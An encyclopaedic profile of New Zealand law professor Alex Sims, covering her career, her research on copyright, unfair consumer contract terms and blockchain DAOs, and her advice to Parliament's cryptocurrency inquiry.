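# Alex Sims: University of Auckland commercial law professor and technology-law commentator

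## Education, academic posts and teaching

Alexandra (Alex) Sims is a New Zealand legal academic and a professor of commercial law at the University of Auckland Business School. She has worked at the university since 2000. Her early research was on copyright and then consumer contracts, and since 2016 most of it has been on blockchain.

A blockchain is a digital record kept by many computers and designed to stop any party from altering it alone. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out agreed steps automatically once set conditions are met. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that applies its rules and manages its funds largely through smart contracts. Disputes over these technologies often involve ordinary questions of commercial law, such as who owes the debts of a DAO that has no directors, or what a buyer can do when a smart contract pays the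 wrong person.

That overlap explains much of the demand for her views. *From classroom to commerce* (University of Auckland, 2023) names her as one of two independent specialist advisers to a parliamentary committee's inquiry into cryptocurrencies. New Zealand's public radio broadcaster uses her as a technology commentator and has introduced her as an expert on blockchain, copyright and consumer law (RNZ, 2024). ALTeR, a research centre at her university, describes her in *Alex Sims* as a "sought-after advisor" to governments, industry groups and international organisations. The parliamentary appointment is better evidence of that demand, because a research centre has reason to praise its own members.

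### From a Steiner school to a lectureship

Most public information about Sims's route into law comes from Sims herself. In *Law and other paradoxes*, the edited text of her inaugural lecture of 16 April 2024, she called herself an unorthodox and accidental academic and went back to her schooldays to explain why.

Sims attended Michael Park School in Auckland, a Steiner school based on the educational ideas of the Austrian philosopher Rudolf Steiner. Pupils called teachers by their first names and wore no uniform. The school assessed their work internally, with an occasional test but no exams, so they did not sit Bursary, the national final-year examination that New Zealand universities then relied on to choose students. Pupils who wanted a university place had to apply early. Sims found school easy, did little work and got mediocre marks. By her last year she had had enough of school and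 did not apply anywhere. In the new year she changed her mind and applied to the University of Auckland, which rejected her because of her marks and lack of Bursary.

She went abroad for two years, first to Sydney and then to London, where she worked at El Vino, a wine bar on Fleet Street. The bar is close to the Royal Courts of Justice and the barristers' offices in the Temple, and most of its customers were lawyers. A co-worker, a New Zealand lawyer on a working holiday, made legal work sound interesting. Sims also gave some of the credit to the many legal dramas she had watched on television. She returned to New Zealand and enrolled in law at the University of Otago.

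After reading the cases for her first tutorial, Sims told the tutor that the judges were obviously "just moving the goalposts around". She thought they knew the result they wanted and manufactured the reasoning to reach it. She told her 2024 audience that in hindsight she should have changed degrees early, and that she carried on even though she knew the law was "a farce".

American lawyers known as the legal realists made a similar complaint in the 1920s and 1930s. They argued that judges often reach a decision first, on grounds of policy, fairness or temperament, and find the legal reasons for it afterwards. The usual reply is that judges are much less free than the realists suggested, because they have to publish their reasons and a higher court can overturn them. Sims did not discuss this debate or name the realists in the lecture. She was recalling her first impression as a student,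 decades later and partly for laughs, and it would be unwise to treat it as a worked-out theory of judging. It does fit her later interest in blockchain. She said in the same lecture that the ability to enforce rules first drew her to the technology, which might well appeal to someone who suspects judges of bending rules, though she did not make that connection herself.

After finishing her law degree (LLB), she went back to London for another two years. She then returned to New Zealand, took the practical training course required of new lawyers there, and did a Master of Commercial Law in the department where she now works. She had not planned to become an academic and was looking for a job as a lawyer in Auckland when the head of the department offered her a one-year fixed-term lectureship. She started in January 2000 and was, as she put it in 2024, "still here over twenty years later".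 She did not explain how the one-year contract led to a permanent post.

The staff list in the University of Auckland's *2026 Calendar*, the university's official handbook, gives Sims an LLB from Otago, a Master of Commercial Law from Auckland and a PhD from Macquarie University in Sydney. She completed the doctorate, on DAOs, in 2021, long after she began teaching. The list also gives the year 2000 next to her name, which by the Calendar's convention is when she started at the university, not when she was promoted. Sims herself is the only source for the refusal by Auckland, the wine bar, the exchange with the Otago tutor and the one-year term of her first contract. Nothing in the official record contradicts these details, and they are unlikely to have been invented to make her look good.

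The lecture gives no year for either of her law degrees, but she must have finished at Otago by about 1997 to fit in the master's degree and the two years in London before January 2000.

### A law department inside a business school

Sims belongs to the University of Auckland's commercial law department, not its law school. The department was new in January 1988, when the university advertised for its first professor of commercial law. According to the advertisement in The Press, *Page 41 Advertisements Column 8* (1988), the department had come out of a division of the Department of Accountancy and was one of five in what was then the School of Commerce. Its staff were to cover contracts, business organisation, finance, taxation, insolvency, competition, labour and, even then, the law of computers and information. Most of the teaching was for the Bachelor of Commerce, with some for the MBA.

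A law faculty differs from a commercial law department mainly in its students. A law faculty trains people who may become lawyers and awards the LLB they need. A commercial law department in a business school mostly teaches future accountants, managers and marketers, who need to know enough law to run a business within it and to recognise when to call a lawyer. The two overlap, however. *Corporate and Commercial Law*, an older page from the University of Auckland's law school, lists staff of the Department of Commercial Law among the teachers of the law school's LLM, a master's degree.

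In November 2024 the university's Vice-Chancellor proposed moving the Faculty of Law into the Faculty of Business and Economics. According to the University of Auckland's review committee, the plan would have created two law departments, one of them for private law and related areas, including Sims's fields of commercial, intellectual property and technology law. Law staff opposed the plan. According to the Tertiary Education Union's *Aborted faculty merger a win for organising collectively* (2025), they feared for their faculty's independence and its reputation abroad, and thought that business interests would carry too much weight in a combined faculty. The Vice-Chancellor put the merger on hold on 5 June 2025. *Law and Business Merger on Pause*, in the student magazine Craccum, describes the joint projects that replaced it, including a working group on a shared graduate school, with each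 faculty keeping its own identity. The 2026 Calendar still places Sims's department in the business faculty.

That department is small, with 17 academic staff in the 2026 list, and Sims is one of its two professors called Alexandra. The other, Alexandra Andhov, joined in 2024 and directs ALTeR, the research centre of which Sims is a member. The University of Auckland's *Our people* lists blockchain among the fields of both, so a reader could easily confuse them. Andhov's other subjects are mostly corporate and financial law and the regulation of new technologies, including AI, while Sims's are consumer law, copyright and other intellectual property, partnerships, societies and the right to repair.

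### Ranks and promotions

New Zealand universities use the title "professor" more sparingly than American ones. An academic normally starts as a lecturer and may rise to senior lecturer, associate professor and then professor, though many never reach the top rank. Professional teaching fellows are a separate grade focused on teaching. The University of Auckland officially treats the rank of professor as recognition of "professional and academic eminence at an international level", according to an Auckland newsletter on promotions in medicine.

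Sims started at the lowest academic rank in January 2000. Neither her lecture nor the Calendar dates her later promotions, so the dates have to be inferred from titles other people used for her at the time. No such evidence dates her promotion to senior lecturer. She was an associate professor by 2017, when the Australasian Law Teachers Association (2017) printed that title beside her name in its journal, and she may have held the rank for some years by then.

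Sims was promoted to professor between 21 August 2023, when the university's article on the cryptocurrency inquiry still called her associate professor, and 16 April 2024, when she gave an inaugural lecture, the public talk with which a new professor traditionally marks the appointment. The promotion may have taken effect on 1 February 2024, if the 2023 round followed the same calendar as Auckland's 2025 promotions to professor in medicine, which took effect on 1 February 2026. Later lists are consistent with this. The University of Auckland's *Academic promotions for 2024 announced* (2024) names 44 new professors, two of them in the business faculty, and Sims is not among them because she already held the rank.

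Sims took about 24 years to become a professor. That is a long time, but her colleague Gehan Gunasekara, a privacy and franchising specialist, took longer. Gunasekara joined the department in 1991 and is among the new professors in the University of Auckland's *2025 promotions to professor announced* (2025). An earlier version of the staff list, the University of Auckland's *Faculty of Business and Economics*, includes only two professors of commercial law, Sims and the head of department, Tana Pistorius. There are now four, following Andhov's arrival and Gunasekara's promotion.

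### Teaching

ALTeR lists two of her courses, "Innovation and the Law" and "Technologies and Compliance". Both titles suit a business school, where students are more likely to launch a product or be responsible for a company's compliance than to argue in court.

Her teaching has probably shifted along with her research. Two undated biographies cover her time as an associate professor. The Big Screen Symposium's *Alexandra Sims*, a speaker's biography for a New Zealand screen-industry conference, lists copyright as her main area of research, publication and teaching. ACAMS's *Alex Sims*, written for an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, describes her as researching blockchain and teaching a wide range of commercial law subjects. The copyright biography seems to be the earlier one, since Sims has said that she knew nothing about blockchain before May 2016, but the year in which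 any particular course began is guesswork.

### Governance roles

Sims has served on the governing boards or committees of several outside bodies, according to a note the university attached to her lecture. They include Consumer NZ, a non-profit that tests products and campaigns for buyers; Telecommunications Dispute Resolution, a free scheme for customers who cannot settle a complaint with their phone or internet company; the Legal Research Foundation, which supports legal scholarship and runs conferences; the Australasian Law Teachers Association, the professional body for law teachers in the region; and BlockchainNZ, an industry group. The note also mentions numerous leadership roles inside the university, without naming any.

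The note gives no dates or job titles, so it is hard to tell how much work each role involved. Only her role in the law teachers' association is better documented. The association's 2017 journal lists Sims as chair of its New Zealand executive, a group of four from the universities of Auckland, Canterbury and Massey. The association had well over 1,000 members at the time. The first two roles in the note are the most relevant to her research, because both brought her close to the complaints of ordinary customers, whom the law on unfair contracts is meant to protect.

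### Profiles that disagree

The Calendar lists Sims as a professor, but two out-of-date web pages still call her an associate professor. One is her profile at The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. The other is *Blockchain’s promise for privacy*, on the University of Auckland's website, which includes an introduction to her.

Sources describe her link with University College London differently. The university's lecture page and the ACAMS biography call her an Associate of the UCL Centre for Blockchain Technologies, while ALTeR calls her a Research Associate. In British universities a research associate is usually a paid early-career researcher, which cannot be what ALTeR means, since Sims is a full professor in Auckland. "Associate", meaning an affiliation with the centre, is the safer term.

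The profiles also differ on her research interests. The Conversation's first-person profile lists AI regulation first among her current interests, ahead of blockchain, and describes copyright and consumer law as "legacy research". The department's staff list puts consumer law and copyright first and omits AI. University web pages are often out of date, and a staff list also has to show students and colleagues what a person can teach or supervise, so an older specialism may stay on it long after the person's research has moved on.

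## Research on copyright and unfair consumer contracts

Sims's early research on copyright was mainly about limiting it. Copyright gives the creator of a book, song, picture or computer program the exclusive right to copy it for a fixed term. The usual justification is that people will create more if nobody else can sell copies of their work. In her inaugural lecture, Sims argued that too much protection "stifles creativity". New work usually borrows from old work, and later authors have to pay for or avoid whatever earlier authors still control.

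Her example in the lecture was blockchain, which she thinks developed so quickly because no intellectual property rights protected it. One technology cannot prove a general rule about incentives. She argues in more detail about the exceptions to copyright, which determine what people may copy without permission.

### Fair use

In *The case for fair use in New Zealand*, Sims (2016) argued that the country should adopt a broad version of fair use, the American rule that allows limited use of copyright works without the owner's permission. New Zealand's Copyright Act 1994 instead lists the purposes that can justify copying, such as criticism, news reporting and private study. A use outside the list infringes copyright even if it does the owner no harm. Under fair use, a court can consider any purpose when deciding whether a use was fair overall, according to InternetNZ's *Discussion Paper on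 Internet/Copyright Issues*. American courts look at the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took and the effect on the market for the original.

Sims relied heavily on the Australian Law Reform Commission, which had recommended fair use for Australia. It found that narrow, outdated copyright exceptions were holding back innovation and that people were unknowingly infringing copyright through reasonable everyday activities.

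She also made the case in an opinion piece for the NZ Herald. Search engines copy websites, which she said was an infringement in New Zealand but fair use in the United States. Google "could never have started in New Zealand", she wrote, because copyright owners would have sued it out of existence. This is speculation, since nobody brought those lawsuits, but it shows the appeal of a flexible rule that lets a company with a new technology at least argue that its copying is fair. Her other main example was text and data mining, the automated search of large collections for patterns. She wrote that New Zealand researchers could not do this with copyright works even when they had paid for access.

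Judges can read even a listed copyright exception narrowly. In *Copyright Act 1994 Review*, her submission to the government's review of the Act, Sims described an older English case about documents on thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. The court rejected a newspaper's defence of criticism and review because the documents were unpublished, and it considered public criticism of them unfair. Fair use would not necessarily have changed the result, because American courts also consider whether a work is unpublished.

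Opponents of fair use call it a pirate's charter. Sims replied in the Herald that if it were, the American creative industries "would have crumbled long ago". The American example is a good answer to predictions of collapse but weaker evidence that fair use would help New Zealand, because American film and music companies also have a huge home market.

Uncertainty is probably the more serious objection. A teacher can check a list of exceptions in advance but may need a judge to decide whether a use is fair. Greer (2016), who also favours fair use in the University of Waikato thesis *Copyright Law in New Zealand*, considers the doctrine "sufficiently certain". A middle course is to add specific exceptions, which a British review concluded would bring many of the benefits of fair use without such a fundamental change, according to AJ Park's *Australian copyright law review recommends 'fair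 use' defence*. Sims's own example of text and data mining gives this some support, because Britain dealt with it through a specific exception. But Parliament can only list uses it already knows about, and InternetNZ noted that New Zealand's last major update had come in 2008.

Sims's submission also criticised the rights as too broad and too long. Copyright then lasted for the author's life plus 50 years, so lyrics written at 22 by someone who lived to 82 would have 110 years of protection. She listed court cases in which companies had used copyright, which is supposed to benefit creators, to protect toilet seats, cattle stops, crocodile-shaped sweets and a cup for an asparagus-grading machine. She argued that visual artists already have strong rights but cannot afford to enforce them in court, and that most have the more basic problem of earning a living from their work. She thought paying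 artists to make art would help them more than stronger copyright. She did not answer the review's question about computer-generated works and AI, a subject she later discussed on radio.

### How the unfair contract terms law works

Early in her career, Sims followed advice to find a second research area and chose consumer law. She became particularly interested in standard-form contracts, which a business writes in advance and offers to all its customers on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

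Judges traditionally asked whether the two sides had freely agreed to a contract, and paid less attention to whether its terms were fair. In *Unfair Contract Terms* (2013), Sims argued that this makes little sense for consumers, who seldom read the small print, may need a lawyer to understand it, and usually deal with staff who have no authority to change it. The article also cites an American experiment with credit-card offers. More people chose an introductory rate of 4.9 percent for six months than one of 7.9 percent for a year, although the lower rate rose to 16 percent afterwards and they ended up paying more interest. The American legal scholar Richard Epstein accepts that consumers make such mistakes but argues that they learn from them, so the law need not intervene. Sims replied that one bad decision can have serious consequences for a person's dependants too.

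New Zealand's government was slow to ban unfair terms in consumer contracts. John Boscawen, then Minister of Consumer Affairs, left a ban out of a consumer law bill because he saw few recorded examples of such terms and expected extra costs for business. He also doubted that a ban would do more than encourage companies to reword their contracts. A new minister reopened the question, and Parliament passed the law in 2013 by amending the Fair Trading Act 1986. It applies to contracts made from 17 March 2015, according to *Consumers and unfair contract terms* (2018) by the Commerce Commission, which enforces New Zealand's competition and consumer law.

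The law covers standard-form contracts for goods or services that people ordinarily buy for personal, domestic or household use, whoever the buyer is. Sims pointed out that a company buying mobile phones for its staff would count as a consumer, while a private buyer of an old army tank would not. Since 16 August 2022 the law has also covered some small trade contracts between businesses, as HGM Legal's *Are you being unfair?* explains.

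A court can declare a term unfair if it meets all three parts of a test:

- It would cause a significant imbalance between the parties' rights and obligations.
- It is not reasonably necessary to protect the legitimate interests of the party it favours. The court presumes that it is not, unless that party proves otherwise.
- It would cause financial or other detriment to a party if the other side relied on it.

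The court must also consider the whole contract and how transparent the term is, meaning how plainly and clearly the business presents it. A "grey list" in the Act gives examples of terms that may be unfair, such as one that lets only the business change the contract. The Act exempts terms that describe the main subject of the contract or set a transparent upfront price, terms that other legislation requires or permits, and some insurance terms.

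Sims used her own home alarm contract as an example. It ran for 36 months and then renewed itself unless either side gave a full term's notice. The company could reasonably argue that the clause was balanced, because it required the same notice from both sides. In practice it would hurt the customer much more, since someone who sold their house could have to keep paying to protect the new owner's property. Sims considered the notice period a clear example of a term that is not reasonably necessary. An alarm company needs some warning that it is losing a customer, but it would struggle to justify three years. The detriment to the customer is the unwanted monthly bill. A court would probably find the term unfair, though there appears to be no published record of a court considering it. The company later cut the period to 12 months, which Sims still thought excessive.

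The company might escape the test by replacing the notice period with a cancellation fee for roughly the same amount. New Zealand's definition of the upfront price includes payments that depend on a later event, so a clearly worded cancellation fee may be exempt however high it is. Yet the grey list includes terms that penalise only one party for ending a contract. Sims pointed out this inconsistency and blamed it on copying Australian law and then changing parts of it.

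Only the Commerce Commission can ask a court to declare a term unfair. Anyone may ask the Commission to apply, but it can refuse. After a declaration, the business must stop using or enforcing the term, which protects all its customers on the same standard contract. The rest of the contract remains binding. A business faces no penalty for using an unfair term before a court declares it unfair, according to the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment's *Fair Trading Act evaluation report* (2019). A business that doesn't expect the Commission to act therefore has little financial reason to change its contracts.

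### Contracts before and after the law

Sims tested whether businesses would change their consumer contracts in response to a new law on unfair terms. About three months before the law took effect, a student on a summer scholarship analysed 114 online contracts from businesses ranging from hairdressers to airlines. The researchers collected the same businesses' contracts again about nine months after it took effect, and Sims and L. Mara published the results in 2016.

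The number of terms the researchers classed as unfair fell 11 percent, from 1,225 to 1,086, according to Scoop's *Mind your Ts and Cs*, a news release about the study. Sims rounded the fall to 10 percent in her lecture. The average per contract fell from 10.74 to 9.52. Sims said in the lecture that every contract had contained unfair terms, but the release lists four exceptions, which were more like delivery terms. The other 110 contracts all still contained unfair terms.

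Only a third of the contracts showed an apparent attempt to comply. Large companies were more likely than small ones to have made changes (39 percent versus 27 percent). Fifty-six percent of the contracts let the business change its prices or what it supplied and still charge customers a termination fee if they left as a result.

The main weakness is that the researchers counted terms that matched the grey list, which, as MBIE pointed out, are not necessarily unfair in context. A business might show that it needs the term, or that the rest of the contract makes up for it. The totals also count minor and severe terms equally. It would be more accurate to say the contracts contained 1,086 *potentially* unfair terms.

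A follow-up study used that more careful wording. In *New Zealand's Unfair Contract Terms Law Fails to Incentivise Businesses to Remove*, Stace, Chan and Sims (2020) reported on research that Victoria University of Wellington carried out with MBIE between December 2018 and August 2019. Sims speculated in her lecture that the ministry wanted another study because hers had made New Zealand businesses look bad. She said the new study confirmed her original analysis, but she co-wrote it, so it was not a fully independent check.

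The researchers examined 134 contracts from 2018 and compared 119 of them with versions from 2015. In *NZ firms still include potentially unfair contract terms*, an article for general readers, Stace and Sims (2020) reported that potentially unfair terms had increased by 9.2 percent. Only 22 of the 119 contracts had fewer of these terms than before, and all 134 had at least one. The most common kind penalised the customer but not the business for breaking or ending the contract. One online encyclopaedia entry on Sims wrongly says that unfair terms did not increase.

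Together, the two studies suggest that the law had very little effect in its first few years. If the 2015 versions were the ones collected after the law took effect, a 9.2 percent rise would put the total only about 3 percent below where it started. This is a rough estimate because the samples were not identical. Boscawen's doubts about the effect of a ban seem more reasonable in hindsight, although he opposed having a law and Sims wanted a stronger one.

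Comparing the same businesses over time is a sensible way to measure change, since differences between companies cannot explain it. But the researchers had no comparison group outside the law, so they could not tell how the contracts would have changed without it. Counting terms also cannot explain why businesses kept them. In her lecture, Sims blamed ethics and weak enforcement, arguing that businesses knew customers could not challenge unfair terms and that "most businesses don't act ethically". Some businesses may not have known about the law, especially small companies without lawyers, which would fit their lower rate of changes. Others may have taken advice and concluded that their terms were justified. The studies support Sims's point about weak incentives better than her view of business ethics.

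### What customers can do

Sims told her lecture audience that if you sign a contract with an unfair term, "you can't do anything about it". She is nearly right under the statute. Customers cannot themselves seek a declaration that a term is unfair, even in the Disputes Tribunal, which hears small claims cheaply. Until a court declares the term unfair, courts and tribunals generally have to enforce it.

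Some unfair terms are exceptions because they also break other consumer laws, which customers can use themselves. A business that refuses all responsibility for faulty goods, for example, is trying to exclude rights that the Consumer Guarantees Act gives every consumer. Customers can also complain to the Commission. By October 2019 it had received 588 complaints about unfair terms since 2014 and had started two court cases.

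One case was against Home Direct, an Auckland mobile trader whose customers could join a voucher scheme. Direct debits continued after customers had paid for their goods, and the money became vouchers that expired after 12 or 24 months. The Commission won a declaration that terms of the scheme were unfair. The other case was against the ticket resale site Viagogo, whose customers had to sue in Switzerland although Viagogo could sue them in their own countries. That case was still before the courts in December 2020.

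The Commission was more active than its court cases alone suggest. It also reviewed contracts in the telecommunications, energy and gym industries, and MBIE found that businesses generally removed terms when the Commission objected. Five large power companies were having to rewrite parts of their contracts in 2016, according to RNZ's *Consumer contracts still unfair despite law change* (2016). Sims, then head of her department, said at the time that the Commission was doing "a really good job" but lacked the resources to police the law. That is a fairer judgement than her 2024 remark that it was "extremely unlikely to do anything".

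Even the reviews may have had limited effect. The Commission had finished reviewing telecommunications by September 2016, yet it was one of the industries where potentially unfair terms rose significantly by 2018. The Commission had looked at fewer than half the companies, so the increase may have come from companies it had not reviewed.

Sims has consistently wanted New Zealand to follow Australia and let consumers challenge unfair terms themselves, including in the Disputes Tribunal. She also wants consumers to be able to challenge fees. With Stace, she recommended warning letters, more industry reviews and a public database of terms that courts have found unfair. In its *Targeted consultation on Fair Trading Act submission*, Consumer NZ likewise wants consumers to be able to take action themselves, and businesses that include unfair terms to be penalised. Australia has since introduced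 civil penalties as part of reforms that the Australian Treasury found broadly successful in its *Review of the amended unfair contract terms protections*.

In November 2025, New Zealand ministers said they had "opted not to progress" proposals to expand the unfair contract terms provisions, according to Scoop's *Crackdown On Underhand Business Practice*. They still planned to raise the maximum fine for a company under the Fair Trading Act from $600,000 to at least $5 million, RNZ (2025) reported. The resulting bill puts unfair contract terms in its most serious category of civil penalties, according to the law firm Hesketh Henry (2026). The bill was still before Parliament according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Fair Trading Amendment Bill* (2026) page, dated 23 November 2026. Because the government dropped the proposed expansion, the larger penalties will probably apply only to terms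 that a court has already declared unfair.

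## Blockchain research and advice to government

Sims came to blockchain by accident in May 2016, while she and a colleague were preparing a grant application on mobile payments. She listened to two podcasts about blockchain, smart contracts and Ethereum, a blockchain designed to run smart contracts. "My head literally exploded," she said in her inaugural lecture. Until then she had dismissed Bitcoin as "weird internet money". Bitcoin is a cryptocurrency, digital money that people can send to each other without a bank because a blockchain records who owns it.

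Sims convinced her colleague that they should study cryptocurrencies instead. By her own account she knew nothing about banking or finance, and many academics thought it unwise to change research areas. The change was risky because she had spent 16 years on copyright and consumer law, and nobody could know in 2016 whether blockchain would matter enough to justify starting again. It worked out for Sims, because the project's report "opened many doors".

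### The 2018 cryptocurrency report

*Regulating Cryptocurrencies in New Zealand* (2018) examined how the country treated cryptocurrencies and what the government should change. Sims wrote it with Kanchana Kariyawasam of Griffith University in Australia and David Mayes, a professor of finance at Auckland who died in November 2017, before the report came out. The New Zealand Law Foundation gave $52,467 towards the research.

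They found that people could legally own and trade cryptocurrencies but had trouble buying and using them. Banks often refused to open accounts for cryptocurrency exchanges, which swap ordinary money for cryptocurrency, or closed their existing accounts. Customers then turned to overseas exchanges, which might face less regulation. In the University of Auckland's *NZ needs to jump on blockchain train* (2018), Sims said that banks claiming to protect consumers might be exposing them to greater risk. That is plausible, but local exchanges can also be unsafe. Hackers stole from Cryptopia, a New Zealand exchange, a few months later.

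The authors were interested in cryptocurrencies mainly as a way of doing business. In one of their examples, when a shipment of New Zealand lamb reached a foreign port, a smart contract could transfer ownership to the buyer and immediately split the payment between the farmer, the shipping company and the tax department.

They accepted that criminals use cryptocurrencies but pointed out that criminals use banks, companies and trusts more. The comparison is weak because banks handle far more money. The share of payments that are criminal would be a better measure. They argued more convincingly that misuse of a technology does not by itself justify banning it.

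Some of their ten recommendations later came about, though it is hard to show that the report was the reason. Tax is the clearest case. In 2018, a business that accepted cryptocurrency risked paying goods and services tax (GST) twice, on the currency and on whatever it sold. The report recommended ending this, and a 2022 law removed GST from cryptocurrencies. The practical effect was probably small. Few if any taxpayers had been paying GST on their bitcoin transactions, according to the advisers' report attached to the Finance and Expenditure Committee's *Inquiry into the current and future nature, impact, and risks of cryptocurrencies* (2023).

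The report also called for clear guidance on how money-laundering law applies to exchanges. The Department of Internal Affairs published guidance in March 2020 that treated businesses providing cryptocurrency services as "financial institutions". Sims, by then one of the committee's two advisers, joined the other in describing this as "likely an overstatement", because some of the services might fall outside the law.

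The banking problem was harder to solve. The report said that exchanges which obey the rules must have access to bank accounts, but in 2022 businesses were still struggling to get them. That year the High Court rejected a similar complaint from money remitters, who send people's earnings to relatives in the Pacific Islands. It found that the banks were acting within anti-money-laundering law. The Reserve Bank began exploring a digital New Zealand dollar, as the report had recommended, but was still designing it in 2023. A proposal to let people pay their taxes in cryptocurrency seems to have made no progress.

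### DAOs as the next kind of company

In a 2019 article in the New Zealand Universities Law Review, Sims argued that decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) were the next stage in the evolution of companies. She started from the standard economic idea that firms exist because of transaction costs. A business that hired outsiders for every job would have to find them, bargain with them and check their work each time, so it is often cheaper to employ staff and put managers in charge. Smart contracts can reduce these costs by applying agreed rules and making payments automatically, so people might be able to run a large joint project without a conventional company.

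Sims also argued that DAOs can prevent people from breaking rules. The 2018 report had already used the example of a family trust to make this point. A trustee who legally owns a house can sell it to a buyer who doesn't know about the trust. The buyer keeps the house, and the beneficiaries can only sue the trustee, who may have left the country with the money. If land titles were on a blockchain, the code could block any sale that the beneficiaries had not approved. Sims and colleagues conceded that this safeguard does not strictly require a blockchain. It would need reliable digital identity, however, because a dishonest trustee could forge the beneficiaries' signatures on paper.

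Tse (2020), in *Decentralised Autonomous Organisations and the Corporate Form*, replied that rigid rules also have drawbacks. If a company's rules require ten directors at a meeting and one drops out, the other nine may sensibly carry on, whereas a DAO's code would stop them. Courts can cancel a contract for fraud, but a smart contract will keep running unless its programmers included a way to halt it.

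Tse's best example is The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum that raised over US$150 million. A hacker found a flaw in its code and moved about US$50 million into a copy of the fund. The automatic rules didn't stop the transfer because the code permitted it, and code can prevent only the kinds of wrongdoing that its programmers foresee. People had to override the record by splitting Ethereum into two versions, one of which reversed the theft and returned the money to investors.

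Sims addressed this problem in her 2021 doctorate. In *Decentralised autonomous organisations*, Sims (2022) concluded that DAOs must be able to change their rules, because their code may contain errors and unexpected things happen. She based the thesis on literature and on interviews with founders, consultants, regulators and people who worked for DAOs. She also analysed 30 disputes from Kleros, an online dispute service. She said in her lecture that the thesis contained far more economics than law, although she had never formally studied economics.

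If any token holder can propose changes to a DAO's rules, somebody has to weed out bad proposals and think about long-term strategy. Giving each token one vote on those changes also gives control to whoever can afford the most tokens. Sims found DAOs trying alternatives such as votes weighted by reputation and "conviction voting", in which a holder's support counts for more the longer they back the same proposal.

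The 2019 article had called for the law to give DAOs legal personality, so that they could own property and sue or be sued in their own name. It also proposed limited liability for token holders, so that they could lose only what they had put in. In the thesis, Sims examined how DAOs could get these benefits through a "legal wrapper", a recognised legal entity set up around the DAO. She concluded that the American limited liability company (LLC) best suited for-profit DAOs, and a registered nonprofit association the others.

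### When a DAO loses a user's money

Suppose someone in Auckland deposits $10,000 with a DAO that lends cryptocurrency for profit and has no registered legal form. A thief uses a programming error to take the deposit, and nobody can identify the thief.

The user probably cannot sue the DAO, because the law does not recognise it as separate from its members. The user could try to sue the programmers, but would have to find them and prove that they owed a duty of care to strangers who relied on their code.

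That leaves the token holders. New Zealand law treats people who carry on a business together with a view to profit as partners, even if they never intended to be. An unregistered DAO may therefore count as a partnership, as Tse pointed out, which would make its token holders personally liable. A holder with a tiny share of the votes but a known address could be sued for the full $10,000 and have to seek contributions from the other holders.

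This case would be hard to win. A holder who bought a few tokens and never voted looks more like a passive investor than a partner. If the user also received tokens, the user might be a partner in the business being sued. A court would probably treat a non-profit DAO as an unincorporated association, and liability might then depend on who had authorised the loan scheme. These difficulties help explain why Sims called the existing rules on partnerships and associations "an ill fit".

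Under her approach, the DAO would operate through an LLC. The user would sue the LLC, and the token holders could lose only their investment. If the user and the DAO had agreed in advance to use an online dispute service, the service would decide the claim instead of a court. Sims argued that courts should not be able to review the service's rulings, because court proceedings are slow and expensive and the parties need a final answer.

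This could leave the user worse off. If the theft emptied the DAO, the LLC has nothing to pay with, and limited liability protects the token holders who might have been able to pay. Shareholders in an ordinary company also have limited liability, but its directors owe legal duties and a liquidator can pursue them, whereas a DAO may have no directors.

The plan to keep courts out is also hard to reconcile with Sims's consumer research. Users would usually "agree" to a dispute service by accepting a website's standard terms, the kind of take-it-or-leave-it contract she had long criticised. Her case for final rulings is much stronger for disputes between experienced token holders than for those with ordinary users.

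In her defence, the right to sue the token holders may be of little use. Many use pseudonyms and live in different countries, and finding them could easily cost more than $10,000. An LLC at least gives the user a named defendant. It would protect users better if the law also required the LLC to carry insurance and let consumers take their claims to court.

### The parliamentary inquiry

Parliament's Finance and Expenditure Committee opened its inquiry into cryptocurrencies on 30 June 2021 and received 263 submissions. Sims and Jeremy Muir, a partner at the law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts, were the independent advisers. They reviewed the evidence, did their own research and delivered a report in October 2022. They partly updated the report before the committee published it in August 2023.

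The Finance and Expenditure Committee adopted all 22 of the advisers' recommendations. Sims and Muir wrote the report jointly, so outsiders can't tell who contributed what. But several recommendations, including better access to bank accounts and more work on a digital dollar, resemble those in the 2018 report.

The advisers wanted the government to encourage the industry actively instead of waiting to see what happened. They reasoned that restrictions on New Zealand businesses would not stop scammers abroad from targeting New Zealanders, and would push customers towards overseas services. But they advised against a complete new set of laws, since the technology was changing so fast that "quick fix" legislation would probably be out of date by the time it passed. Their main proposals were:

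- clearer guidance on how existing law applies, and a working group to coordinate government agencies
- a regulatory "sandbox", in which businesses could test new products under supervision with some rules relaxed
- enough resources for regulators to deal with scams, and financial advice rules that cover digital assets sold as investments
- a bank account, if necessary with the state-owned Kiwibank, for any business that a bank had improperly turned away.

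Sims and Muir were more cautious about DAOs than Sims had been in 2019. They thought New Zealand would need to change its law, but recommended waiting for an international consensus and then moving quickly. They did not want to copy Australia's planned new type of company for DAOs, because company law would not suit DAOs that don't aim to make a profit.

An opinion piece in the Otago Daily Times compared the inquiry's proposals to a "crypto lobbyist's wish list" and pointed out that both advisers sat on the executive council of BlockchainNZ, the industry group. This is a fair objection to calling them "independent". It applies less to Sims's other blockchain roles. She has represented New Zealand on the blockchain advisory board of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and is an associate of University College London's blockchain centre.

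Industry ties do not make the advice wrong, and a small country has few blockchain experts without them. A lobbyist's wish list would also be unlikely to include more money for regulators. The "wish list" label fits the tax section better, where the advisers saw merit in considering a concession that would let investors put off paying tax until they converted their cryptoassets back into ordinary money.

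In the *Government Response to Report of Finance and Expenditure Committee* (2024), New Zealand ministers welcomed the report and listed related work already under way, but did not commit to any of the 22 recommendations. According to Chambers and Partners' *Blockchain 2025* (2025), the government had since begun to implement selected recommendations. The advisers had not wanted a comprehensive law on cryptoassets yet, and New Zealand still had none, according to the same publication.

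### Money that enforces rules

In 2018, Sims and her co-authors mostly saw automatic control over spending as useful. A smart contract could ensure that money was spent only on its intended purpose. Their example was GovCoin, which the British government had tried for benefit payments. They acknowledged the criticism of it but thought such a system could greatly reduce fraud.

By 2024 Sims was worried about the same ability to enforce rules. She asked her lecture audience to imagine being unable to buy a plane ticket because they had exceeded their carbon allowance for the year or had not behaved as well as they could. Banks can already block payments, but a customer can usually try another bank or pay in cash, which would not be possible if the rule were built into the only money available.

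In the published lecture, Sims objected to people having no choice about which money they use or how they spend it. The digital dollar she had twice encouraged the Reserve Bank to work on could have that effect if the government could set conditions on spending it and cash disappeared. She did not mention the project in the lecture, and she said new forms of money were fine, especially if they worked with smart contracts.

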